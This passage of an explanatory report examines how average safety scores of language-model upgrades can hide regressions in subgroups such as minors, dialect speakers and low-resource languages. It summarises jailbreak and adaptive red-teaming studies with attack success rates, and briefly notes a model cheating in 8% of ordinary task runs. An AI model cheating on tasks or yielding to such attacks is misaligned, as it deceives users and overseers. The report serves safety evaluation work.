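Because the search develops new attacks for each model, the four models were not tested on the same prompts. As a check, Mitra ran the same 400 prompts on each. Gemma 3 again did worst, at 11.3%, compared with 5.2% for Gemma 2 and 4.6% for Gemma 4.

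Attacks developed against the other Gemma generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, while attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself succeeded 33.7% of the time. A developer who tested Gemma 3 with the attacks that had worked on Gemma 2 would have concluded that the model had become much more resistant to attack, when it had probably become less resistant.

The small model used as the judge is another weak point, because a larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 replies it had labelled harmful, including 6 of 9 on misinformation. The tested models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so the effects of generation and size are hard to separate.

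*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with much larger samples. The researchers combined each of 1,357 harmful passages with nine ordinary requests, such as to translate or summarise the text, which gave 12,213 replies per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced harmful text in 44.8% of its replies and GPT-5.2 in 35.5%, but the rate in each model's worst category rose from 67.6% (sexual content) to 80.6% (violence).

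Six of the ten categories got worse, including harassment, hate and graphic violence. Large improvements on sexual content and self-harm lowered the average. If all ten categories had equal weight, the average would have fallen only from 40.3% to 39.4%.

However, nobody would have upgraded directly from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2. Chu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo, which came between the two and did better than either. It produced harmful text in 21.7% of replies overall and 41.1% of replies in its worst category. For GPT-4 Turbo users, GPT-5.2 was worse both on average and in its worst category.

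Also, some of these replies may not be failures. The test counts a faithful translation of a violent passage as harmful, though a historian or a content moderator may need one. The grader, OpenAI's moderation tool, matched human labels only about 80% of the time.

The clearest example from successive releases is older and comes from content moderation, where a model labels other people's text instead of answering users. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) asked five OpenAI models released in 2022 and 2023 to label text as toxic or non-toxic. The text consisted of 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

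When text-davinci-003 replaced text-davinci-002, accuracy with the simplest prompt rose from 80.3% to 86.2% on the comments but fell from 83.9% to 65.5% on the GitHub discussions. Combined accuracy rose from 80.8% to 83.1%, while the lower of the two accuracies fell from 80.3% to 65.5%. The same happened with two of the other three prompts.

A drop of 18 points on 174 items is too large to attribute to chance. As in the invented upgrade, the average improved because the group that gained was much bigger. With equal weights for the two sets, the average would have fallen.

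The study is better known for its finding on negative flips, which are answers that change from correct to wrong after an update. Ma and colleagues treated every pair of older and newer models in the group as a possible update, which gave ten pairs. In 87.9% of the cases where accuracy improved, there was at least one negative flip. This is a low threshold, because one new error among hundreds of items is enough to meet it.

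More importantly, 90% of the new errors on GitHub were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. A site that relied on these models would have exposed its users to abuse that it used to catch.

### Evidence of steady improvement

*Strata-Sword* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on about 700 jailbreak prompts in English and Chinese, at three levels of complexity. It reached a more optimistic conclusion, reporting that safety had improved markedly over time.

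Newer models handle direct harmful requests much more safely than early ones, and most no longer comply with them. Vicuna-7B, an early open model, gave unsafe replies to 50% of these requests in English and 73% in Chinese. The three Qwen3 models gave unsafe replies to at most 2% in either language, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave none.

But the trend comes from comparing different developers' models, not successive versions of the same model. Zhao and colleagues contrast Vicuna and Mistral with newer models such as Llama 3 and Oyster, a set of models trained specifically for safety. In the one direct succession among OpenAI's chat models, however, GPT-5's average unsafe rate was higher than GPT-4o's in both English (17.2% against 13.3%) and Chinese (14.7% against 12.0%). On the most complex English prompts, the rate rose from 35.0% to 48.5%.

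The results in *Strata-Sword* show that a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B is safer than the original in both English and Chinese. Zhao and colleagues write that it is less safe in Chinese, with the rate rising from 19.7% to 24.0%, but they took the starting figures from the row for Qwen3-14B. The correct starting figure for Chinese is 26.1%. The rate rose only for Chinese prompts at the middle level of difficulty, from 21% to 27%, and with 100 prompts that difference could be due to chance.

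The studies that compared actual successors give the optimistic view better support. Qwen's vision-language models improved substantially over two generations according to both graders, and Gemma 4 had the lowest overall rate in its family. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a surprising regression than an uneventful upgrade, which would make regressions look more common than they are.

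### How often the exact pattern appears

Shi and colleagues, Mitra, and Ford and colleagues together report scores for separate slices across nine upgrades from one chatbot model to its successor. The table uses Qwen-Guard's grades for the first two upgrades and the appendix figures for the last four.

| Upgrade | Average | Worst slice | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL | Better | Better | None (one by GPT-5's grades) |
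| Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL | Better | Better | None |
| Gemma 1 to Gemma 2 | Better | Better | 3 of 7 |
| Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 | Worse | Worse | 5 of 7 |
| Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | Better | Better | 1 of 7 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Worse | Better | 1 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | Worse | Worse | 2 of 2 |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | Better | Better | None |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | Better | Better | 1 of 2 |

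None of the nine comparisons shows a better average alongside a decline in the worst slice. Both improved in six, and both got worse in two. The pattern does appear in the toxicity labels from 2022. It also appears in chatbots when the comparison skips a version, as with Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, or with gore in OpenAI's August card. Customers who skip versions could therefore encounter this pattern more often than those who adopt every release.

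A regression in some other slice is more common, occurring in three of the six upgrades that improved both figures, or four by GPT-5's grades. Most of these regressions are small or uncertain. Gemma 4's, for instance, comes from a single run in which the copyright rate reached 69.4%, while the rate was 2.8% in each of the other two runs.

Nine upgrades are too few to reliably estimate how often a version that is safer on average is less safe for some groups. The studies also use broad groups. None of the three scores users under 18 separately, and the only one that covers several languages combines eight of them into one group. These tests would have missed both losses in the invented upgrade.

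## Reading the average before trusting it

The first step in reviewing an upgrade is to take its average apart. An average unsafe rate is a sum with one term for each slice:

average unsafe rate = (share of slice 1 × unsafe rate of slice 1) + (share of slice 2 × unsafe rate of slice 2) + …

The average can fall because the unsafe rates fell or because the groups' shares changed, so a reviewer needs both the rates and the shares for each version.

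### Choosing the weights

Most developers' averages weight slices either by their share of use or equally. The choice can determine whether an upgrade looks safer. Weighted by use, the invented upgrade lowers the average from 4.55% to 2.84%. With equal weights, the old average is (4 + 6 + 10 + 5) / 4 = 6.25% and the new one is (2 + 4 + 14 + 8) / 4 = 7.0%, so the upgrade looks less safe.

Weighting by use is the right way to estimate how many unsafe responses a version will produce, provided the rates come from ordinary use, but small groups hardly affect the result. Equal weights give small groups more influence, but the result then depends on how the testers divide up the users. If they split English-speaking adults into three slices by country, each with the same rates as before, there are six slices and the equally weighted average improves from 5.5% to 5.3% without any change to the model.

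Severity weights count some unsafe responses as more harmful than others. In the invented upgrade, the two groups that gain have 19,000 fewer unsafe responses per million conversations, and the two that lose have 1,900 more. The upgrade would do more harm than good only if an unsafe response in the losing groups were more than ten times as harmful as one in the other groups. If only responses to minors got extra weight, they would have to be more than 58 times as harmful. There are moral reasons to give some harms more weight, but testing can't determine how much. It therefore helps to calculate the break-even weight and ask whether it is plausible.

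The same calculation works for shares. The invented upgrade lowers the average as long as the two losing groups make up less than about 34% of use, with the ratio between them unchanged. They make up 5%, so the average would still fall if the estimated shares were slightly wrong. The same check works for OpenAI's August 2026 scores, where the average improved from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol but the score for gore got worse. Gore would need about 41% of the weight to cancel the improvement, if the other seven categories shared the rest equally.

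A business that builds on a model should calculate the average using the share of its own users in each group, not the developer's. Suppose a tutoring service has equal numbers of English-speaking adults and users under 18. For this service, the hypothetical upgrade raises the average unsafe rate from 4.5% to 5.0%.

The average does not reflect anything the testers leave out. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists among its limitations that it covers only the hazards in its standard and does not test sustained interactions. A decline like the one in GPT-5.6 Sol's long conversations about self-harm would not affect the benchmark's grades.

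### When every slice gets worse and the average improves

So far the shares have been the same for both versions. If they differ, the average can improve even though every slice gets worse. Suppose a developer scores each version on a sample of that version's live conversations, and between the two samples an advertising campaign brings in many people with homework questions. "Easy" conversations are on everyday subjects, and "hard" ones are on subjects such as drugs, weapons and self-harm.

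| | Old share | Old unsafe rate | New share | New unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy conversations | 50% | 2% | 90% | 3% |
| Hard conversations | 50% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| **Average** | | **11%** | | **5.2%** |

The new version is less safe in both kinds of conversation, yet its average is less than half the old version's. The improvement comes entirely from the larger share of easy conversations.

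This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. Edward Simpson described it in 1951. A well-known medical case compares two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A succeeded more often than treatment B for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). But B had the better overall rate, 83% against 78%, because doctors had used A mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. *Causal Confirmation Measures* is one of the papers that resolve the case by comparing the treatments on the same mix of stone sizes, and it finds that A does better. With the mix of all 700 patients, A's adjusted success rate is about 83% and B's is about 78%.

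The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that a reversal is impossible if each subgroup makes up the same share of both sides of the comparison. The entry also cites simulations in which reversals occurred at most about 3% of the time, though it cautions that real data may not fit their assumptions. The risk is probably higher when testers rebuild a test set between versions, because they may add many prompts of one kind.

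If each slice makes up the same share of the test for both versions, the change in the average must also lie between the smallest and largest changes in the slices. In the invented upgrade, the average falls by 1.71 points, which lies between the best slice's fall of 2 points and the worst slice's rise of 4. In the example with homework questions, the average falls by 5.8 points although the slices rise by 1 and 5. Outside readers can quickly check a developer's published results this way. If the average moves by more than any slice, or in the opposite direction to all of them, the shares must have changed or the slices do not cover the whole test.

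### Separating the rates from the mix

A short calculation shows how much of a change in the average comes from each source:

change in average = sum of [old share × (new rate − old rate)] + sum of [(new share − old share) × new rate]

The first sum is the within-slice effect, which is how much the average would have changed if the mix had stayed the same. In the example, it is 0.5 × (3 − 2) + 0.5 × (25 − 20) = +3.0 points, a rise from 11% for the old version to 14% for the new one. The second sum is the mix effect, which is 0.4 × 3 − 0.4 × 25 = −8.8 points. Together they give the observed change of −5.8 points.

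The method comes from demography and economics. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces it to a 1955 paper by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who wanted to know, for example, how much of the difference between two groups' death rates was due to their different age structures. Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca separately published regression-based versions in 1973 to study wage differences. Kitagawa's version requires only the shares and rates, not individual records, so a developer could publish enough for outsiders to do the calculation without releasing anyone's conversations.

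The size of each effect depends on which version's figures are the reference. The formula above uses the old mix and the new rates. With the new mix and the old rates, the within-slice effect is +1.4 points and the mix effect is −7.2. Kitagawa averaged the two, which gives +2.2 and −8.0. All three calculations show that the new version is less safe within the slices and that the change in mix hid this. But if some slices improve and others get worse, even the sign of the within-slice effect can depend on the reference, so a developer should choose the reference mix before seeing the results. For a release decision, the most useful reference is the mix expected after launch.

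The split can also be wrong if the slices are too broad. The hard conversations in the second sample may have been harder than those in the first, for instance because more were about weapons and fewer about drugs. Part of the rise from 20% to 25% would then be a mix effect inside the slice. Giving both versions the same prompts avoids this problem, because every slice and sub-slice then makes up the same share of both samples.

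### The invented upgrade involves no paradox

The mix of use is the same before and after the invented upgrade, so the mix effect is zero and the whole fall of 1.71 points is a within-slice effect. The average is correct. It falls even though two slices get worse, because those slices make up only 5% of use.

If the mix of prompts has changed, a reviewer should ask for both versions' results on the same prompts, or at least recalculate both averages using the same mix. Even with identical prompts, the average can hide a loss in a small slice, which only a slice-by-slice comparison will reveal.

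### When to go by the slices and when by the total

When the results for individual groups and the overall result point in opposite directions, the more detailed group results are sometimes the wrong ones to trust. Pearl (2013) argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that we can't decide which to trust from the numbers alone, because the answer depends on what caused what.

In one of Pearl's medical examples, men and women differ in how likely they are to get a treatment and how likely they are to recover. Treated and untreated patients should then be compared separately for each sex, because the treatment does not change anyone's sex. In another, the data are divided by patients' blood pressure after treatment, and the treatment works partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would remove part of the treatment's benefit, so the combined data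 give the right answer.

The table of easy and hard conversations can illustrate both cases. In the original story, an advertising campaign changed the mix. The new version did not cause that change, so the change shouldn't count in its favor. The results within each slice are therefore the right ones to use, and they show that the upgrade made the product less safe.

Now suppose the same figures describe short and long conversations. With the old version, half of conversations became long, and 20% of those included an unsafe response. The new version directs people in distress to help early on, so only the most difficult 10% of conversations become long, and 25% of those include an unsafe response. The new version caused this change in the mix, so the fall in the overall unsafe rate from 11% to 5.2% is a real benefit. A reviewer who looked only at the rate for long conversations would reject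 an upgrade that had prevented many unsafe responses.

Pearl's general rule, the back-door criterion, sets two conditions for relying on the slices. The choice of version must not affect which slice a conversation falls into, and the slices must account for every reason the version and the safety results might be linked, other than the version's own effect. A user's age usually meets the first condition, but conversation length, the number of tools an agent uses and whether the model refused do not. The second condition is harder to meet. If the new version went first to paying subscribers, who differ from other users in many ways, dividing the results by age would not make the comparison fair.

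Often nobody knows exactly why the mix changed. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) finds that when an unobserved cause lies behind the data and can take three or more values, there is no general rule for choosing between the slices and the total. A randomized experiment is better because it avoids this question by assigning users to the old or new version at random. The two groups are then alike apart from luck, so any systematic difference in their totals is due to the version.

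Pearl's rule and randomized experiments help a reviewer work out whether an upgrade reduces unsafe responses overall, but not whether a loss of safety for one group, such as minors in the hypothetical upgrade, is acceptable.

An upgrade can also change who uses the product. A version that works much better in Amharic may attract more Amharic speakers. If the model's unsafe rate in Amharic is higher than the average, the overall rate could rise even though the model has become safer for every existing user. Under Pearl's "sure-thing" theorem, an action that improves every subgroup's outcome is guaranteed to improve the total only if it doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes.

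### Saturated tests and changed graders

An average can also hide a loss when it includes saturated tests, where most models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose an average combines five tests, and both versions score 99% on four of them. If the score on the fifth falls from 80% to 70%, the share of unsafe responses on that test rises by half, from 20% to 30%, but the average falls only from 95.2% to 93.2%.

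Some widely used safety tests are saturated. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page marks that benchmark, a set of 400 harmful requests, as saturated. The lab says the same of XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the safety test WildGuardTest from its Decision Index because of "high saturation". It also added three tests, reduced the weights of three others and introduced a new scoring method. Because of these changes, a model's scores on the first and second versions of the index are not comparable, even if the model has not changed.

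Two scores from tests with the same name may not be comparable either. The original HarmBench disguises its requests with 16 attack methods and grades the replies with a model based on Llama 2. The results on the Stanford page come from HELM Safety, a leaderboard that uses the same requests without the disguises and a different grader. A model would probably look safer on the direct requests, so a developer could report an improvement by comparing an old score from the original HarmBench with a new one from HELM Safety. XSTest is also graded differently in HELM than in the original study, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page.

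### What a safety index can hide

A composite index adds another layer of averaging by combining several tests into one score. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, is one example. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), it uses four public evaluations and one that the firm developed to test whether refusals hold up under common attack methods.

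The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would rank first. The firm gives refusals more weight because the index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns.

This is a sensible way to compare products, but it means the index can rise when a model becomes less safe. Suppose refusals have two-thirds of the weight. An old version refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, and scores 83. A new version refuses 85% and answers 90%, and scores 87. The new version complies with 50% more harmful requests (15% instead of 10%), but its safety score is higher because it answers more harmless ones.

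The weights can change which model ranks higher, as results from FORTRESS, the benchmark behind one of the five evaluations, show. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* page gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a risk score of 14.09 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of 21.8. OpenAI's o1 has a higher risk score, 21.69, but a much lower over-refusal score, 5.2. Subtracting both scores from 100 and weighting them equally puts o1 ahead, 86.6 to 82.1. Giving risk three-quarters of the weight puts Claude ahead, 84.0 to 82.4.

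The Safety Index also leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. A version could get worse in all of these areas without its score falling. The firm left them out deliberately and plans to add more of them later.

Refusals are an imperfect measure of safety, even for the harms the index includes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can instead of simply complying or refusing. Its example is a question about the energy needed to ignite fireworks, which might come from someone planning a display or building explosives. A grader that looks only for refusals could mark a safe, partial answer as a failure. Artificial Analysis reduces this problem by choosing harms with no legitimate use.

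Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. This reflects what a determined attacker could do with each. But if a developer replaced an open model with a closed one, the score could improve because of the safeguards around the new model, even if the model itself was no safer.

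An index is more useful when its parts appear beside the total. The research group EuroSafeAI gives each part of its index equal weight. On its *Research Output* page, DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 71 overall, which counts as "Good". Its three parts score 48, 96 and 68, and the first counts as "Poor" because it is below 50. The page also has a very mild case of the pattern in the invented upgrade. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the total rose from 75 to 76 while one part fell from 60 to 59, a change small enough to be chance.

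Some organizations don't report a total. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes a separate result for each hazard. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a single attack has a 5.7% chance of succeeding for chemical misuse and a 6.2% chance for biological misuse, and the model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. Because these rates measure different things, an average of the three would have no clear meaning. Separate results make it harder to rank two versions when some rates rise and others fall, but they let a reviewer see which hazard got worse.

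## Choosing which slices to test

A slice-by-slice comparison can reveal regressions only in the slices that someone thought to score. In the invented upgrade, adults who use widely spoken languages other than English seem to benefit, because their unsafe rate falls from 6% to 4%. Suppose a tester divides this group into people who write in the standard form of their language and people who write in a dialect.

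| Slice | Share of use | Old unsafe rate | New unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other widely used languages, undivided | 15% | 6% | 4% |
| Standard form | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| Dialect | 3% | 10% | 16% |

The same model now has a different worst slice. Dialect writers, at 16%, are worse off than adults who use low-resource languages, at 14%. The dialect writers' loss didn't show before because they were counted within a larger slice that improved overall.

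Splitting a slice can never lower the highest unsafe rate among the slices, because at least one of the parts must have a rate as high as the whole. If the tester kept splitting until each slice held a single response, the worst slice would have an unsafe rate of 100% for any model that gave even one unsafe response. A claim about the worst slice therefore means little without the list of slices and the reasons for choosing them.

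### Slices fixed in advance

Some groups belong on the list regardless of earlier results. The law protects some of them. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans AI systems that harmfully manipulate people by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. If a developer's own policy sets a stricter standard for users under 18, the developer needs to test whether the model meets it. Other groups are at known risk, such as people who are thinking about self-harm, or blind users who rely on a model to describe what they can't check for themselves. Speakers of other languages and dialects belong on the list because developers do much of their safety work in standard English. Keeping the same list from release to release also makes slow declines easier to see.

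It is risky to guess which slice on the list is the worst and test only that one. Many people assume that models are safest in English and least safe in low-resource languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, using 315 prompts in ten languages. They ran 16 models, most at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million replies.

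English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. When the researchers refitted their statistical model with other languages as the reference point, that number ranged from 19 to 22.

The 22 cases are not independent, because they include all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of a single DeepSeek model and two of Claude's five. If each model is counted once, English was worst for 6 of 16. The difference was large for Grok, which gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rates were all close to 3%, so its ranking may reflect small differences. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as most people would expect.

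Grok failed to understand the prompts in only about 2% of cases, too few to explain its better results in other languages. After correcting for those cases, English was still at least six points worse than Swahili, Javanese and Bengali. On a second set of prompts, English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok ones had left it, so the worst language can depend on the prompts even within one family of models. A developer has to score every language on its list, including English, for each version.

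### Local subjects and translated prompts

A translated test still reflects the concerns of the people who wrote the original. Zhang and colleagues' prompts include questions about US Social Security numbers and the FBI. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts that were perfectly translated but gave unusually different results from the English versions, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12.

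*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) starts from local harms instead. A team with regional expertise wrote 500 prompts on subjects such as caste superiority, religious hatred and false cures, drawing on real posts from forums and messaging apps. Native speakers then translated the prompts into 12 South Asian languages. A test written for American users and translated into Hindi would probably contain few prompts like these. But because the team wrote them in English, the translations may not capture how someone would raise these subjects in Odia or Tamil.

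GPT-4o labelled replies from ten models as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. The same prompt got the same label in every language only 12.8% of the time. This figure overstates the danger, because a change from a safe answer to a refusal also counts as a disagreement. Replies in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi were more often refusals or ambiguous, and one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. A language can be the worst slice for unhelpful refusals without being the worst for unsafe replies, so testers should say which they are measuring.

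### Combinations of attributes

Some failures affect only a combination of groups, such as teenagers who write in Hindi. Testing every combination is impossible because the number grows too fast as attributes are added. Ten attributes with four values each produce 40 slices that specify one attribute, 720 that specify two, 7,680 that specify three, and nearly 9.8 million in total. In general, *k* attributes with *m* values each produce (*m* + 1)^*k* − 1 slices, because a slice can specify any of an attribute's *m* values or leave that attribute open. The formula subtracts 1 to exclude the case where every attribute is open, which is the whole test set.

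Most of these slices contain very few prompts. In the invented upgrade, if minors are as likely as adults to use low-resource languages, minors who use them account for about 0.04% of use, so a random sample of 12,000 prompts would include about five from this group.

Testers therefore have to write prompts for small combinations deliberately. A good reason to pick a combination is that one attribute might weaken a protection that people with the other attribute rely on. For instance, a model that recognizes teenagers partly by their slang may miss them in languages where it has seen little slang.

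### Searching recorded attributes

People who build models don't always know which slices matter, even after a long time exploring the data, as Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. Their tool, Slice Finder, searches for slices automatically. It needs a table with one row per test item, listing the item's attributes and how badly the model did on it. To compare two versions, they suggest using the new version's loss minus the old one's. For safety grades, an item would score +1 if only the new version's reply was unsafe, −1 if only the old version's was, and 0 otherwise. The search then has four steps:

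1. Slice Finder sorts numbers such as age into ranges and puts rare values into an "other" group.
2. It lists every slice with one condition, such as "language = Amharic", and compares the average score in the slice with the average in the rest of the data. The result is an effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.
3. It sets aside slices with small effects and tests the others for statistical significance, starting with the largest slice.
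4. It reports the significant slices and adds one more condition to each of the others, such as "Amharic and health questions". The search repeats until it has found as many slices as the user asked for or has none left to try.

In one example, a model that predicted people's incomes had an average loss of 0.35 overall but 0.56 for people with doctorates, who made up about 400 of the 30,000 records.

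Slice Finder cannot find a slice if nobody recorded the attribute that defines it. It also stops dividing a slice after reporting it, so it might flag Amharic without showing that the whole problem lies in Amharic health questions.

The effect-size threshold matters too. Chung and colleagues used 0.4 in experiments. A search with that threshold would miss the regression for low-resource languages in the invented upgrade, which has an effect size of at most about 0.35. A lower threshold makes more sense for safety tests, although it produces more false alarms. Because Slice Finder compares each slice with the rest of the data, it can flag a slice that merely improved less than the others, so testers still have to check whether the slice itself got worse.

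### Searching by content

Sometimes the attribute that matters is not in the records. Some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to look for chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. These models often made mistakes on X-rays without a drain, which is dangerous because those patients may not have been treated yet.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find such slices from the content of the items. The method first converts each input and each of a large collection of phrases into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does this with a system trained to give an image and its description similar embeddings. Next, it groups inputs that have similar embeddings and on which the model made the same kind of error. Finally, it averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts what is typical of the group's most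 common class, and describes the slice with the phrase that best matches the remainder.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the slice-finding tool Domino on 1,235 problems where they already knew which slice the model did badly on. Domino found only 36% of these slices, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers warn that a tool like this could give people a false sense of security.

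The tests used photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, so the 36% figure may not apply to chatbots. Testers could adapt the method by embedding the prompts and looking for clusters in which only the new version gave unsafe replies.

### What adaptive red teaming adds

Slice Finder and Domino only sort items already in a test set. In adaptive red teaming, people or AI systems choose each new attack based on the model's earlier replies, which lets them find failures that no prompt in the test set would trigger.

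A well-designed attack that fails can also be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. Kaur (2026), of the security company APIsec's research lab, gives an example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a high-risk one. An ordinary test would need about 4,400 prompts, all answered safely, to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, a failed campaign is no evidence either way. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and testers rarely know the rates for a real campaign.

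Red teamers miss whatever they don't think to try. When an attack succeeds, they learn that a failure is possible but not how often ordinary users will run into it. To compare two versions, they need to put the same effort into attacking each, as Mitra did with the Gemma models.

### Confirming a slice on fresh data

A search picks slices because they look bad, and some look bad only by chance. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight tests at the usual 5% significance level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a search can run thousands of tests. Statistical corrections reduce this problem, but retesting the slices on new data is a more direct check.

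Testers should describe the slice precisely enough for a colleague to decide whether a new prompt belongs to it. They should then collect or write new prompts that fit the description, run both versions on them, and judge the slice by those results alone. If the unsafe rate rose from 10% to 20% on the original prompts but only from 10% to 13% on the new ones, the second result is the better estimate. The first is probably too high, because testers found the slice by searching for bad results.

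### When the group is only a guess

Testers often don't know which users belong to a group. Chat services may have to estimate age, for example, and errors in the estimate can hide a regression. Suppose the developer in the invented upgrade has a system that detects 80% of minors and wrongly flags 2% of adults. Adults outnumber minors 99 to 1, so about 71% of the flagged users are adults. If these adults are typical of all adults, the unsafe rate among flagged users falls from 4.7% to 4.3%, even though the rate for actual minors rises from 5% to 8%.

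Testers can avoid this problem by writing prompts to represent teenagers or by using volunteers whose ages they have checked. Disability is harder to study in real conversations because many disabled users never mention their disability, and those who do may ask different questions from those who don't.

### Graders and translations that vary by language

Automated graders may be less accurate in some languages, and it is hard to predict which. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test using more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that automated and human graders in that test differed most in Japanese and Telugu, even though Japanese has plenty of digital text.

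Zhang and colleagues had two people check GPT-5.2's grades in each language. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 1.00 in Swahili, 0.96 in English and 0.73 in both Chinese and Bengali. With only 30 replies per language, a few disagreements could account for these differences. In *IndicSafe*, the average kappa across languages was 0.63. Many studies don't allow this kind of check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes several that report their graders' reliability only for all languages combined.

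Grading errors distort comparisons between languages more than comparisons between versions. Suppose a grader misses 30% of unsafe replies in low-resource languages. The invented upgrade's increase in unsafe replies from 10% to 14% would then look like an increase from 7% to 9.8%. The regression would still be visible, but the low-resource slice would appear safer than an accurately graded slice with a true rate of 10%.

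If the new version's unsafe replies are subtler, a grader can miss enough of them to hide the regression. A grader that missed half would report 7% for both versions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that automated graders of AI agents missed nuances and were more lenient than human graders in most languages. Their verdicts differed from those of human graders about 23% of the time for one model and 28% for another. People who speak each language should therefore check a sample of replies from both versions.

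Translation can also change how difficult a prompt is. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali who checked translations for Zhang and colleagues found notable or serious problems in 11% of them. One Bengali prompt asked how to "warm" a car instead of how to hot-wire it, and the grader marked 57% of the replies as unsafe. That result is little evidence of how models respond to requests for help with car theft in Bengali. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the prompt-specific differences between languages, so the main danger is a few bad translations in a small slice.

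### Choosing slices after seeing the results

An evaluator who chooses slices after seeing the results can often justify either verdict with correct figures. To justify approving the hypothetical upgrade, they could report two slices: English-speaking adults, whose unsafe rate falls from 4% to 2%, and everyone else, whose rate falls from 6.75% to 6.2%. To justify blocking it, they could report minors, adults who use low-resource languages and people who write in dialects, whose unsafe rates all rise.

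*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) measures how much such choices can change a result. The researchers trained thousands of simple models to predict who has public health insurance in the United States, then scored each model's fairness across racial groups in 28 ways. The scoring methods differed in whether they combined all minority groups into one or excluded certain groups, and in which part of the population they covered. The fairness score runs from 0, for equal error rates, to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9.

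Some of this spread probably comes from very small groups, where one or two people can change an error rate a lot. Language models might give less extreme results. But the study shows that someone could make the same model look fair or unfair without changing its predictions. Simson and colleagues propose calculating the score under every plausible set of choices and examining the whole range, so that nobody can present only the most convenient score.

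The developer can also register the slices before running the test. This means writing down how it will define each slice, which prompts and grader it will use, and what result will count as a regression, then filing a dated copy with someone outside the team. *Reproducibility* (2025) explains that registration lets reviewers tell a prediction from an explanation devised after seeing the data. It also notes that registration can lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends registration along with reporting results by group. The two work well together because registering a slice is of little use if the developer publishes only the average.

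Registration can't stop a developer from testing privately first and then registering only slices that look good, or from choosing slices so broad that gains for some groups offset losses for others. Both are harder if an outside reviewer picks some of the slices, or if the developer has to keep its previous list and explain any changes.

Registration also should not be a reason to ignore a problem that turns up later. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) advises presenting unregistered results as exploratory or preliminary. If a tester noticed the dialect regression only after the results came in, the developer could report it as exploratory, then write new dialect prompts and run both versions on them before deciding whether to release the new one.

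## Testing whether a slice really got worse

After choosing the slices, testers have to work out whether a worse score in one of them reflects a real change or chance. Language models often answer the same prompt differently between runs, and a different set of prompts would have given somewhat different scores.

### Counting the disagreements

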